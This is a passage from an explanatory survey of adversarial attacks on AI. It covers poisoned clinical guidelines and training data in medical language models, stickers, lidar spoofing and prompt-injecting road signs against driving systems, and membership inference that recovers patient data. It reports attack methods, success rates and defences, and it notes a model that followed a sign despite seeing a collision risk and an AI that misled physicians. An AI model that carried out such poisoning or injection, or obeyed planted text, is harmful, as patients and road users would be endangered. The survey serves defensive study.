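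Obedience to authority appears to matter less than the preprint's title suggests. Without the reminder, the models chose an unsafe action in 16.0% of outputs when a superior gave the order and in 14.3% in the control condition, where nobody pressured them. The unsafe request alone therefore accounted for most of the failures, and authority added less than two percentage points. The reminder had a larger effect than removing the pressure.

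The experiment produced more than ten million outputs from only 601 cases, so it provides much less evidence than ten million separate cases would. The 16,800 answers to each case came from different models, prompts and repeated runs, and 501 of the cases were variants of only 50 templates. Omar and colleagues report a confidence interval of 6.4 to 6.5 percentage points for the overall improvement. The interval is very narrow because of this repetition, and the benefit could be quite different for requests unlike those in the templates.

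Repeating the runs helped measure consistency. In 80.4% of the groups of ten matched runs, all ten answers fell in the same category, according to Market Business News. Some of the other groups included both safe and harmful answers to the same request, so a hospital that tried a prompt once and got a safe answer could easily draw the wrong conclusion. The researchers did not compare the model with human clinicians on these cases, and they present the work as a proof of concept, not an estimate of risk in hospitals.

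### Altered guidelines

An attacker can target a system that uses retrieval-augmented generation by corrupting the library from which it retrieves documents, without changing the prompt or the model. In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 500 invented hospital cases, each with two versions of a guideline excerpt, and asked which version was more trustworthy. One version was authentic, and the other contained a single alteration, such as a changed dose or a missing warning.

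The models chose the altered guideline in 40.6% of 10,500 decisions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The rate was only 11.9% when the altered guideline contained signs that it was out of date, but 61.7% when the alteration removed a drug warning. Removing a warning misled the models more often than inserting text that told them to prefer the altered document, which produced a failure rate of 43.8%.

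The models chose whichever version of the guideline came first in about 73% of decisions. They identified the authentic guideline 82.3% of the time when it came first, but only 36.7% of the time when it came second. The researchers randomised the order, so these figures separate the effect of position from that of content. They also suggest that an attacker who can get a document to the top of the search results is much more likely to succeed. In about two-thirds of the failures, the model described the two guidelines as equivalent, even though their clinical content differed.

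The exact failure rates for different alterations are uncertain because the counts that Omar and colleagues give for each type add up to 12,002 decisions and 5,616 failures, well above their stated totals of 10,500 and 4,266. They do not explain the discrepancy in the main text. The order effect does not depend on those counts and is large enough to be convincing.

*How to make Medical AI Systems safer?* (Zuo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on libraries of X-rays and their reports. The attacker has no direct access to the library but can submit new entries when its owner updates it. The researchers measured F1, which combines the share of a model's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positive cases it finds. On one set of chest X-rays, LLaVA-Med-1.5, a medical vision-language model, scored 58.00 with a clean library. False text lowered the score to 53.73,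 and false text combined with misleading images lowered it to 47.08. Misleading images alone raised it slightly, to 59.10. Another model, Qwen-VL, showed the same pattern on a different set. The attacks made answers worse in general, a more limited result than making a model give a wrong diagnosis chosen by the attacker.

### Training on bad advice

Poisoning the training data affects a model before any clinician uses it. Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced a very small part of a language model's training text with medical misinformation. The poisoned models gave more harmful answers than models trained on clean text but scored about as well on standard medical benchmarks. An attacker could publish such misinformation on the web and wait for a developer to collect it, without breaking into any system.

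Alber and colleagues also proposed a check that does not depend on the language model. It extracts medical claims from an answer, looks them up in a knowledge graph (a database of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases), and flags any claim the graph does not support. This is a sensible way to catch false statements, but it is less useful when an answer is dangerous because it omits something. The guideline with a missing drug warning, for instance, might contain no false claims.

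Yang and colleagues studied a later stage, fine-tuning, in which someone gives an existing model additional training for a particular job. Their attacker fine-tunes a model on harmful answers and distributes it for others to use. The researchers trained each model on up to 1,000 patient notes paired with such answers, then tested it with ordinary prompts. As a control, they fine-tuned the same model on normal answers to the same notes. Some of the results were:

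| Model | Recommendation | Before fine-tuning | After clean fine-tuning | After poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Vaccine | 88.1% | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o | Dangerous drug combination | 1.0% | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | Vaccine | 99.5% | 100% | 12.9% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | Dangerous drug combination | 3.0% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| Llama-2 70B | Vaccine | 8.0% | 86.6% | 2.5% |
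| Llama-2 70B | Dangerous drug combination | 1.5% | 1.0% | 80.6% |
| PMC-Llama 13B | Vaccine | 36.0% | 88.6% | 2.5% |
| PMC-Llama 13B | Dangerous drug combination | 2.5% | 1.5% | 74.1% |

The Llama-2 70B results show why the clean control matters. Clean fine-tuning raised the model's vaccine recommendation rate to 86.6%, 84 percentage points higher than fine-tuning on poisoned answers. Compared with the model before fine-tuning, poisoning seems to have lowered the rate by only about five points, because the model rarely recommended the vaccine to begin with. PMC-Llama's inability to follow instructions had protected it from malicious prompts but did not protect it from poisoned fine-tuning.

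A poisoned model gave bad advice on the targeted task in response to ordinary questions, without needing a secret trigger in the patient's notes, so a hospital that tested that task would have a good chance of noticing. General medical exams were much less useful for detecting the poisoning. On one benchmark, GPT-4o scored 80.8% after clean fine-tuning on drug recommendations and 80.2% after poisoned fine-tuning. The largest difference was between the same two models on another benchmark, where the clean one scored 67.7% and the poisoned one 61.2%. Sampling error would not easily explain that gap, but few buyers would take a score of 61.2% as a sign of sabotage.

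The harmful answers themselves were also hard to detect. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to distinguish clean answers from malicious ones, its accuracy was below 1%. Guessing would get about half right in a balanced test, so GPT-4 probably accepted nearly all the malicious answers as clean.

The researchers had somewhat more success with rewording each prompt before the model answered it. This lowered the attack success rate by an average of about 43% on the fine-tuned GPT-4o, but by only 17% on Llama-3.3. An attacker who expects this defence can include reworded prompts in the poisoned training data. When the researchers did that, the benefit shrank to about 10% for GPT-4o and disappeared for Llama-3.3. Poisoned fine-tuning also tended to leave larger values in the model's weights, but to recognise them a hospital would need a clean version of the model for comparison, which it may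 not have.

### Does the number of poisoned samples matter more than their share?

*Poisoning attacks on LLMs require a near-constant number of poison samples* (Souly et al., 2025) tested backdoors in language models of different sizes and found that the number of poisoned documents needed stayed roughly the same as the models and their training sets grew. This challenges the assumption that a larger training set protects a model by diluting the poison. If 250 documents are enough, they make up 2.5% of a set of 10,000 but only 0.025% of a set of a million. A developer who looks for suspicious proportions would find the larger set harder to inspect, though poisoning it would take the attacker no extra work.

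This result makes sense if the trigger almost never appears in clean data. The model can then learn a response to the trigger without contradicting anything else it has learned. Adding more clean documents doesn't help much, because almost none of them contain the trigger. The main backdoor in the experiments was also a simple one that made the model produce gibberish. Training a model to give persuasive wrong advice about a particular illness could take more examples.

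*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) extends the finding from language models to medical imaging. The researchers analyzed 41 earlier studies and used eight hypothetical scenarios, but attacked no systems themselves. They argue that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a medical model regardless of the size of its training set. In one scenario, someone adds 250 to 300 poisoned X-rays to a million others, and the resulting model misses pneumonia in certain groups of patients.

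The evidence for this step is weak. Abtahi and colleagues cite *BadNets* for the numbers on convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, but that study is best known for backdoors in classifiers of handwritten digits and road signs. For vision transformers, a newer type, they cite a 2018 paper that cannot have tested them, because researchers introduced vision transformers in 2020. A few hundred poisoned samples may well be enough to compromise some image classifiers, but these citations do not establish a fixed number for hospital scanners.

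Abtahi and colleagues explain the fixed number by counting how often the model is exposed to poisoned images. If training passes through the data three to five times, 250 poisoned images provide 750 to 1,250 exposures, however many clean images there are. This works best when the trigger is an artificial mark that clean images lack. It works less well in their pneumonia scenario, where the trigger is the patient's demographic group, because clean images from the same group counteract the poisoned ones during training.

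For example, suppose the million X-rays include 10,000 correctly labelled pneumonia cases from the targeted group. The 250 poisoned images would make up 2.4% of that group's pneumonia cases, and training for accuracy would tend to favour the labels on the other 97.6%. Adding clean images would then offer some protection, because if the hospital collected ten times as many, the attacker would need about ten times as many poisoned images to keep the same share.

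The fine-tuning experiments do not show whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned samples or on their share of the training data. Yang and colleagues found that harmful recommendations became more common as the percentage of poisoned samples rose, and that the effect on CT and X-ray recommendations levelled off only at around 75%. But their training set had a fixed size, so the number and the share rose together. Separating the two in medical imaging would require keeping the number of poisoned scans constant while varying the number of clean ones, with both an artificial mark and a natural patient characteristic as triggers.

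### Are newer models safer?

Yang and colleagues found no sign that newer models are steadily more robust. Llama-3.3 70B was more susceptible to both of their attacks than the older Llama-2 models, and GPT-4o was no more robust than GPT-4. The team suggests that developers improved the training data and general performance without addressing the weaknesses that attackers exploit. The PMC-Llama result suggests that models may also become easier to misuse with malicious prompts as they get better at following instructions.

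Models that reason step by step before answering may do better. In the guideline experiment, Omar and colleagues found that three such models identified the authentic document 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 57.4% for the other 18. However, three models is a small sample, and they report two different p-values for this comparison, one below 0.001 and one of 0.054. The best reasoning model, DeepSeek Reasoner, scored 78.2% overall but below 50% for missing warnings and dosing errors. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model without special reasoning, scored 72.8%, higher than the other two reasoning models.

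Models that diagnose better do not necessarily have better safeguards. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* compared seven models and found that DeepSeek-R1 and a reasoning version of GPT-4o were the best at diagnosis, but all seven were substantially vulnerable in simulated attacks on their safeguards.

This evidence is older than its publication dates suggest. The instruction study appeared in a journal in September 2026, but an earlier preprint, *LLMs Can Do Medical Harm*, had reported the same overall rates in November 2025. The newest models named in the guideline experiment also date from 2025. It is an open question whether the much more capable models released during 2026 resist these attacks better.

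### Would anyone do this?

Sceptics object that real attackers would rarely have the access these attacks require, and that anyone who had it could do harm in easier ways. Someone who can alter a scan on a hospital's network could perhaps change the written report instead. A clinic that wants to defraud an insurer can bill for an examination that never took place. Abtahi and colleagues describe their scenarios as projections, not documented incidents, and rate their confidence in each as medium or low.

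They reply that routine access is enough for poisoning. Radiology technicians, laboratory staff and research coordinators add data to medical systems as part of their jobs, and some of that data later trains models. These insiders would not need to see the model's code or break into the computers that train it. This answers only part of the objection. They would still have to know which data the developers will use and how they will label it, and would have to wait for the new model to reach patients, when a person with a grudge or a false claim to file has quicker options.

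Scale is a better reason for concern. Changing one report harms one patient, but a poisoned model from a commercial supplier could reach every hospital that buys it. Abtahi and colleagues imagine such an attack affecting 50 to 200 institutions. A government or criminal group might think that worth the trouble even if a dishonest clinic wouldn't. Finlayson and colleagues' argument about insurance also becomes stronger as algorithms take over approving claims, because a fraudster then has to get past the algorithm.

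The objection that attacks are unlikely is weakest for language models that read documents from many sources. Planting a sentence in a document takes less skill than calculating an adversarial image, and some failures need no attacker. A hospital could forget to remove an old guideline, or a tired manager could ask for something unsafe. Clinicians may not catch the result, since *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that an AI instructed to mislead physicians raised their rate of harmful decisions from 2% to 49%. Hospitals therefore have reason to test how a model handles bad documents and unsafe requests, even if they doubt that anyone will forge a tumour on a scan.

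## Attack experiments on automated driving, from simulators to cars on sale

Road signs are easier to tamper with than medical scans, because anyone can put a sticker on a sign, while forging a scan takes access to a hospital's network. However, an attack can fool the model that processes a car's camera images without making the car drive dangerously, or even differently. A radiology model gives one answer per scan, but a car's camera photographs the same sign dozens of times during an approach, and tracking, planning and control software processes the results before the brakes respond. To find out how often attacks change the way a car drives, researchers have tested complete driving software in simulators, small robots and cars on sale, as well as single models.

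### Attacks on a single component

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt et al., 2018) describes the best-known early experiment, in which black and white stickers on a stop sign made an image classifier classify it as a speed limit sign. A driver would probably have taken the stickers for vandalism. The *BadNets* experiments of 2017 planted a backdoor in a classifier, so that a small sticker on a stop sign triggered the same error.

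Other researchers attacked lidar. A lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of its laser pulses, so an attacker can create false distances by sending pulses to it. According to *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), Petit and colleagues replayed a lidar's pulses from another position, which produced false points farther away than the attacker's device. Shin and colleagues later placed false points closer to the lidar than the device was, where a car would have more reason to brake. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues put the maximum range at 1 metre for Petit's attack and 5 metres for Shin's. They found no earlier lidar attack on a vehicle that driving software was controlling.

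### From a missed frame to a missed sign

Suppose an altered stop sign makes a detector miss it in 80% of frames. The camera takes 20 frames a second, and the sign is in view for two seconds before the car has to start braking, which gives 40 frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the sign in all 40 is 0.8^40, or about 1 in 7,500. An attack with a high success rate per frame would then almost never hide the sign for the full two seconds.

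But consecutive frames are nearly identical, so if glare or the viewing angle helps the attack in one frame, it probably helps in the next. In the extreme case, the detector misses the sign in every frame on 80% of approaches and in no frames on the other 20%. The miss rate per frame is still 80%, but the chance of missing the sign altogether is now also 80%.

| How the misses are related | Calculation | Chance of missing the sign in all 40 frames |
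|---|---|---|
| Every frame is independent | 0.8^40 | 0.013% |
| Frames within each half second share the same result | 0.8^4 | 41% |
| All frames in the approach share the same result | 0.8 | 80% |

The table assumes that one detection is enough for the car to respond. Many driving systems use a tracker, software that links detections from frame to frame and starts following an object only after several detections in a row. If the tracker requires three in a row, and the misses are independent, the chance that 40 frames contain no run of three is about 78%. The car would therefore ignore the sign on most approaches, even though the detector found it in eight frames on average. Requiring a run filters out momentary false alarms, but it also helps an attacker who wants to hide an object.

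Researchers therefore can't tell much about how an attack affects the car from its success rate per frame unless they also measure how the misses cluster and find out how the rest of the software handles them.

### Complete driving software in a simulator

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Wang, Luo and colleagues ran this kind of test with stop signs. They printed signs carrying the most effective published attacks, filmed them from the road from 45 metres down to 4 metres away, and measured how often each detector found them. Then they applied those rates in a driving simulator. The simulated car had a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software and standard controllers for steering and speed. In ten trials each at 25, 30 and 35 mph, it never ran a stop sign.

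The attacks had worked against the detector itself, with a success rate that averaged about 45% and reached 71.2%, but mostly at the wrong distances. A car at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop. With one of the attacks, the detector still found the altered sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away, so the tracker was already following the sign when the car had to brake. The success rate first reported for Eykholt and colleagues' method against a detector, 63.5%, covered distances from 0 to 30 feet (about 9 metres). A car doing 30 mph cannot stop within that distance, so it hardly matters whether the detector detects the sign there.

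The 71.2% is an average over nine distance ranges. In the five farthest, beyond 20 metres, that detector never found the unaltered sign either, so the attack did not cause those misses. Between 10 and 20 metres, it found the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

The tracker and the rest of the software had protected the car only from attacks designed without taking them into account. Wang and colleagues redesigned the patterns to work at the distances where detecting the sign still affects braking. The success rate per frame rose by about a third on average, but the share of runs in which the car passed the stop line rose by around 70 percentage points. At 35 mph, one redesigned attack made the car run the sign every time.

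The car's software settings also affected the results. One of the original attacks caused no violations in the main test at 35 mph, but it caused violations in half the runs when the tracker dropped an object after five misses in a row and the car braked gently. With the same tracker and hard braking, it caused none, because the car had longer to react. Another tracker tolerated 40 misses in a row, or two seconds at 20 frames a second.

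The simulation may understate the danger because it deleted each detection at random at the measured rate, which treats misses within a distance range as independent. If real misses come in runs, a tracker could lose the sign more often than it did in the simulator.

Wang and colleagues tested a T-shirt with a printed pattern that hides a pedestrian from a detector. Even the original design led to collisions in about 47% of simulated runs, and the redesigned one did so in about 82%. Attacks on detectors can therefore affect driving more often than the stop sign results suggest.

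In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) tested three complete driving agents built by other people: TCP, NEAT and Rails. The agents were entries in a public competition in the CARLA driving simulator, and the researchers left their code unchanged. The attacker knew the weights of each agent's vision model but nothing about its other software, and could place a printed pattern in the scene. Some patterns were designed to stop the car and others to steer it out of its lane.

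The stopping attacks worked on all three agents. The steering attacks made the vision model plan a path to the left, but the car kept to its lane. TCP and NEAT compare the model's planned path with a GPS route, and if the two differ too much, they steer towards the next point on the route. Their controllers, which convert a planned path into steering and throttle, also weakened the effect. When Wong and colleagues switched off TCP's GPS rules, the attack pushed the car out of its lane. NEAT stayed in its lane even without the rules, probably because of its controller. Even when the researchers replaced the model's output with a constant left turn, the agents' rules kept the cars in their lanes.

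A GPS route shows the direction of the road but not the obstacles on it. This probably explains the difference, since nothing else in these agents could contradict a false reason to stop. An unexpected stop may also be dangerous in traffic, so counting it as a harmless failure would be a mistake.

The experiment covered two locations in one simulated town, and none of the three agents used lidar. Wong and colleagues also turned off the simulator's lighting effects on the patterns, which removed a difficulty of using printed patterns outdoors. Their results are better evidence about which parts of a driving agent block an attack than about how often an attack would succeed on a road.

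### Small vehicles and models that read signs

Driving agents built on a vision-language model are also vulnerable to prompt injection through signs. Burbano and colleagues tested this on DriveLM, which receives six images, three from the front of the car and three from the rear. From nuScenes, a public collection of street recordings made by a test vehicle, they selected scenes in which a wrong command could lead to a collision, such as a car waiting at a crossing while pedestrians are on it. They then added the attacker's sign to the image digitally.

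They ran the agent with two general-purpose models, GPT-4o from OpenAI and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model with public weights. The 81.8% success rate on DriveLM was for GPT-4o, on the images that the researchers had used to develop the signs, and the rate on new images was almost the same. They also recorded how often each model named the attacker's action when there was no sign at all:

| Model | Test | Without the sign | With the sign |
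|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | DriveLM, new street images | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | DriveLM, new street images | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| GPT-4o | Small robot, sign on the vehicle ahead | 4.3% | 87.8% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | Small robot, sign on the vehicle ahead | 17.4% | 54.3% |

InternVL was wrong in a third of the street scenes without any attack, so the sign raised its error rate by only about 18 percentage points, and the margins of error on the two rates overlap. GPT-4o was far more accurate without the attack but far easier to manipulate. Burbano and colleagues attribute this vulnerability to its better reading of text. The medical models that were good at following instructions showed a similar pattern.

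In the robot test, the researchers put a second small vehicle in the way, so the correct command was to stop. They printed the signs on paper and photographed the scene through the robot's camera in different light and from different positions. In one example, GPT-4o identified that driving forward could cause a collision but still output the command to proceed, because the sign indicated that it was safe. Better obstacle detection would not have prevented this error, since the model had already detected the obstacle.

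The researchers also measured how much a sign's wording and appearance each contributed to the attack's success. When the attacker wanted DriveLM to drive on, carefully chosen colours with poorly chosen words succeeded 58% of the time with GPT-4o. Well-chosen words in plain black and white succeeded 66% of the time, and well-chosen words and colours together succeeded 84% of the time. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so bystanders might not understand what a sign was for.

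These results don't show that today's robotaxis are vulnerable. DriveLM is a research agent, and it ran on two general-purpose models from 2024 that had no special training for driving. The 81.8% measures the agent's answers about still images, with no moving car involved. In a robotaxi, separate software could block a language model's recommendation to drive into a pedestrian. The attacker also knew the agent's system prompt and could practise on the same model, which would be difficult with a company's private software.

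The experiments show what can happen if a company lets such a model choose the vehicle's actions without an independent check. In a simulated drone landing, the drone landed on whichever roof the model chose. The model always chose the safer roof when there was no sign, but the drone landed on the unsafe roof in 92% of runs when there was one.

### Lidar spoofing at road speed

Older lidar attacks worked on stationary sensors or on vehicles moving at walking pace. Sato and colleagues built a roadside device that finds a car's lidar by the infrared light it emits, tracks it as the car approaches, and fires laser pulses at it. The device could aim at a car travelling at 60 km/h from 110 metres away. The attacks either created false objects in the lidar's measurements or erased real ones. At 60 km/h, an erasing attack succeeded at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres from the obstacle,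 about the car's braking distance.

Newer lidars have features that make this harder. Some vary the timing of their pulses at random, which defeats attacks that depend on predicting the next one. Others use pulse fingerprinting, in which the lidar checks whether a returning pulse has the pattern it sent. Manufacturers added this mainly to stop lidars on nearby cars from interfering with each other, but it also blocks many false pulses. A rapid enough stream of pulses can still match the pattern by chance. Sato and colleagues used this to develop an attack that removed more than 96% of the points in the targeted area.

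Against a car travelling at 60 km/h, however, they report complete success for this newer attack only until the car was 40 metres from the obstacle. If the obstacle reappeared at that point, the car would have about twice the distance it needed to stop.

The team also attacked a vehicle running Autoware.ai, an open-source driving system. The vehicle failed to detect an SUV-sized object and crashed into a mock parked car. Of these lidar experiments, this one most strongly links a false sensor reading to a collision. However, Sato and colleagues explain on the project's website that the removal test took place at 5 km/h, on a private road at night. They demonstrated a high-speed attack and an actual crash in separate experiments. They also assumed a straight, flat road and a known sensor height, and a robotaxi that also had cameras and radar might have detected the obstacle with those sensors.

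### Cars on sale

Researchers have fooled production cars for years, usually one model at a time. In 2019 Keen Security Lab, part of China's Tencent, put small stickers on a road, and a Tesla on Autopilot steered towards the opposite lane. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported consistent success with altered speed limit signs against a commercial system. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi and colleagues (2020) briefly projected images of people and road signs, and driver assistance systems treated them as real. Like McAfee's result with tape on a speed limit sign, these are historical results for particular versions of each product.

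In 2025, several of the researchers who had run the stop sign simulations published a broader test. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* covers four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from best-selling brands in the United States. The team couldn't inspect the cars' software, so they developed each of three published sign-hiding attacks on two publicly available detectors. They tested stop signs on two of the cars and 25 mph speed limit signs on three, for a total of 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign.

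Of these, 28 never worked, and two worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the same attacks had averaged 51.6% when the original researchers tested them on detectors the attacks were not designed for. An attack with a reported rate of 89.8% failed on every car. Both successes were against one car's stop sign recognition, and one came from an attack with a reported rate of only 18.9%. Reported success rates were therefore poor predictors of which attack would work on which car.

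The team tried each combination only three times. An attack that succeeds 60% of the time would still fail three times in a row about 6% of the time, so a rate of zero for one combination is weak evidence that the car is immune. The overall pattern is much more convincing than any single result. The team ran the tests at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. The low speed gave the cars far more time to recognise a sign than they would have at normal speed.

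The researchers also found that some of the cars keep a sign in memory after it disappears. They displayed a sign in front of a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. An ordinary tracker would have dropped it within about three seconds.

This memory of detected signs makes hiding a sign harder and faking one easier. To hide a sign, the attack has to work during every stretch of the approach that is long enough for the car to store a detection. If it works in a share *x* of the frames in each of *m* stretches, the estimated chance of hiding the sign is *x*^*m*. Faking a sign has to work in only one stretch, so the estimated chance is 1 − (1 − *x*)^*m*. With an 80% rate and four stretches, the estimates are 41% for hiding and 99.8% for faking. With a 50%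 rate and five stretches, they are about 3% and 97%.

When the team applied this calculation to one published hiding attack, its average success fell from 56.8% of frames to 6.6% of approaches, even though the attacker knew everything about the detector. For a method that could both hide and fake signs, the estimates were 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for faking. The higher estimate for faking fits with the 97% that researchers later reported for false signs in production cars.

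The formula treats the stretches as independent, so it has the same weakness as the first row of the table above. If the same glare affects the whole approach, a sign is easier to hide than the formula suggests.

Memory also doesn't explain why the attacks failed on these cars, because the only car without it resisted every attack and the only car that was fooled had it. Differences between the cars' detectors probably matter more here than memory, which the researchers present as one possible major factor. The two attacks that defeated the fooled car's stop sign recognition failed to hide speed limit signs from it.

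In all of these tests, an attack counted as successful if the sign failed to appear on the car's display when it should have. A driver could still see an altered stop sign and brake. The consequences would be more serious in a car that adjusts its speed or stops by itself in response to signs, but the experiment did not measure them.

### What the defences can do

Using several kinds of sensor is the most obvious defence, since a sticker that fools a camera does not affect a lidar. How much this helps depends on how the car combines the sensors' readings. Suppose an attacker can hide an object from the camera 80% of the time and from the lidar 50% of the time, independently, and can create a false object at the same rates. If the car brakes when either sensor detects an object, the attacker can hide an object from the car 40% of the time and make it brake for nothing 90% of the time. If the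 car brakes only when both sensors detect one, these figures are reversed. Designers therefore have to decide which error is worse, and an attacker who knows their choice can try to cause the other.

In practice, one sensor may also have more influence than the rest. *SoK* (2025), an overview of sensor attacks on vehicles, traces how a false lidar reading leads to a collision. One of the conditions is that lidar dominates the combined result. Wong and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers designed physical objects to evade cameras and lidar at the same time. Lidar also helps little with the content of a sign, because it can confirm that a board is there but is poorly suited to reading the print on it.

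Tracking over time works best against brief disturbances. It would help against an image that flashes up for an instant, if the car reacts only after several detections. It is much less useful against a sticker that stays on the sign, and Wang and colleagues showed that an attacker can design attacks that defeat it. A longer memory helps the tracker retain real signs, but also makes it retain false ones.

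A map can supply a speed limit or the position of a stop sign that the camera has missed. It can also expose a fake sign, though roadworks create genuine signs that no map contains. The car has to know its position to use the map, and an attacker can interfere with that too. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) used false lidar signals to mislead a robot about its position during a long journey. The paper notes that a car is typically less than a metre from its lane markings, so even a small error in position could matter.

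Plausibility checks compare a model's output with other information available to the car. TCP's GPS rules, for example, made steering attacks impossible in at least 30% of the locations in the simulated town. These checks need few resources and don't depend on recognising the attack. But Wong and colleagues note that the rules can cause errors in ordinary driving, and GPS signals can be spoofed.

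Other cars could provide a check that doesn't depend on the victim's sensors. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks*, compare a car's lidar scan with those of its neighbours. The method works because an attacker can usually spoof only one vehicle at a time, so a false object will be missing from the other scans. It requires neighbours that have lidar and a trustworthy way of sharing the data, so it wouldn't help on an empty road.

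Improving the sensor also has limits. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) described randomising the shape of lidar pulses as probably the most appealing defence, because it was cheap and fast. In 2025, Sato and colleagues found a way around the pulse fingerprinting in commercial lidars. A more complex pattern would be harder to match by chance but would need more laser power, which could harm people's eyes.

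The simplest defence for vision-language models would be to ignore all written text, but then the car could not follow a temporary sign or respond to a worker directing traffic. Checking the identity of whoever gives an instruction is feasible in a household but not on a public street. Burbano and colleagues conclude that the vehicle has to assess whether an instruction is appropriate to its surroundings and task. Their robot test suggests that this assessment should not be left to the same model, since GPT-4o identified the danger of a collision and still followed the sign. A separate module that measures the distance to obstacles and can override a command to proceed would be more likely to prevent a collision. It would not prevent a sign from stopping the car unnecessarily, and many safety systems are designed to stop when the situation is unclear.

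## Experiments that recover personal data from trained models

An attacker can obtain personal data by studying a system's answers, without making it give wrong ones as the attacks described so far do. Hospitals remove patients' names before sharing records with developers, but researchers have still recovered information about patients from trained models, supposedly synthetic scans and the updates that hospitals exchange during joint training.

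### How confidence reveals membership

Models often make slightly more confident predictions on records in their training data than on new ones, and membership inference exploits this difference. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) described an attacker who can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs.

In the strongest current version, the attacker submits a copy of the patient's record, such as a chest X-ray, and notes the model's confidence in the correct diagnosis. High confidence alone is weak evidence that the model was trained on the X-ray, because some X-rays are easy to diagnose. The attacker therefore uses reference models, trained on similar data, to estimate how confident a model would be if it had been trained on this X-ray and if it had not. The attacker then determines which case better fits the observed confidence.

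Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, calculated how well this attack works on a single record. They converted each confidence *p* to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) and compared models trained with the record ("in") and without it ("out"). The attack's AUROC for that record is

Φ((μin − μout) / √(σin² + σout²)),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the converted values, and Φ turns a number of standard deviations on the bell curve back into a probability. The result is the chance that a model trained on the record is more confident about it than a model trained without it.

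Suppose that models are typically 95% confident about an unusual skin lesion if they trained on it and 50% confident if they did not. For a common mole, they are 88.5% confident if they trained on it and 88% if they did not. If the standard deviations are all 1 in log-odds, the attack's AUROC is 0.98 for the lesion and 0.51 for the mole. In a group of 10 patients with such lesions and 990 with such moles, the average AUROC is about 0.52. A developer who checked only the average would conclude that the attack was barely better than guessing.

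### Risk for each patient in seven datasets

Knolle and colleagues looked for such patients in two datasets of chest X-rays and one each of mammograms, skin photographs, retinal images, electrocardiograms (ECGs) and emergency department records. For each dataset, they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients, so that every patient's records were used to train 100 models and left out of the other 100. They scored each patient by their most exposed record, because identifying one record is enough to reveal that the patient was in the training data.

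The attacks did little better than guessing across whole datasets, but every dataset included a small group of patients whose scores were close to 1. Using each patient's highest score exaggerates the risk somewhat, because a patient with many scans has more chances of a high score by luck. But with 100 models on each side, the standard error of a score near 0.5 is only about 0.04, so luck cannot explain scores above 0.95.

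The attacker needs to query the target model only once and doesn't need its weights, but the usual attack requires the patient's record and at least one reference model. Some patients remained exposed even when the attacker had only part of the record, such as their age, sex, main complaints and vital signs on arrival at the emergency department. Radanliev and colleagues list rounding or truncating the confidence scores that users receive as a simple countermeasure.

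Knolle and colleagues also attacked two publicly available chest X-ray models, using a third public model as the reference so they did not have to train any models themselves. The attacks achieved AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.65. The members came from one hospital's dataset and the non-members from another's, so part of the success may have come from differences between the hospitals. The team expects a real attacker to face such differences too.

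Even with a score of 0.98, an attacker could not identify members with certainty. For the unusual lesion in the example, a threshold that wrongly names 1% of outsiders would correctly name about 73% of members. Half the patients in the experiments were members. If only one in 1,000 equally exposed people were a member, about 7% of the people the attacker named would be members. The threat is greater for someone the attacker already suspects was a patient at a particular clinic.

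*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) considers how much an attacker must already know. An attack that needs only a few ordinary facts would be much more worrying than one that needs a nearly complete record, which may reveal little new information. Even then, the one new fact could still be serious. For example, learning that someone's record was used to train a cancer clinic's model gives away their diagnosis.

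### Who is most exposed

The most exposed records came disproportionately from small groups. Knolle and colleagues compared the top 1% of records by risk with each dataset as a whole. In the emergency department data, records of patients with Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, appeared in that top 1% more than twice as often as expected. Records of Black patients appeared 31% more often. Mammograms with findings suspicious for cancer appeared almost 13 times as often as expected, even though the models were trained only to classify breast density and were not given the tumour findings.

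A plausible reason is that a model can learn the features of a common case from thousands of patients but has only a few individual records to learn a rare one from. Group size explains only part of the pattern, since its correlation with risk was weak to moderate. Differences in breast density probably also affected the comparison by race in the mammogram data.

Risk rose with the capacity of the model. On the skin photographs, the share of patients with a score of at least 0.95 changed as follows:

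| Model | Image size in pixels | Patients with near-perfect attack scores |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 64 × 64 | None |
| Larger convolutional network | 64 × 64 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Vision transformer | 64 × 64 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Same vision transformer | 128 × 128 | 1 in 10 |

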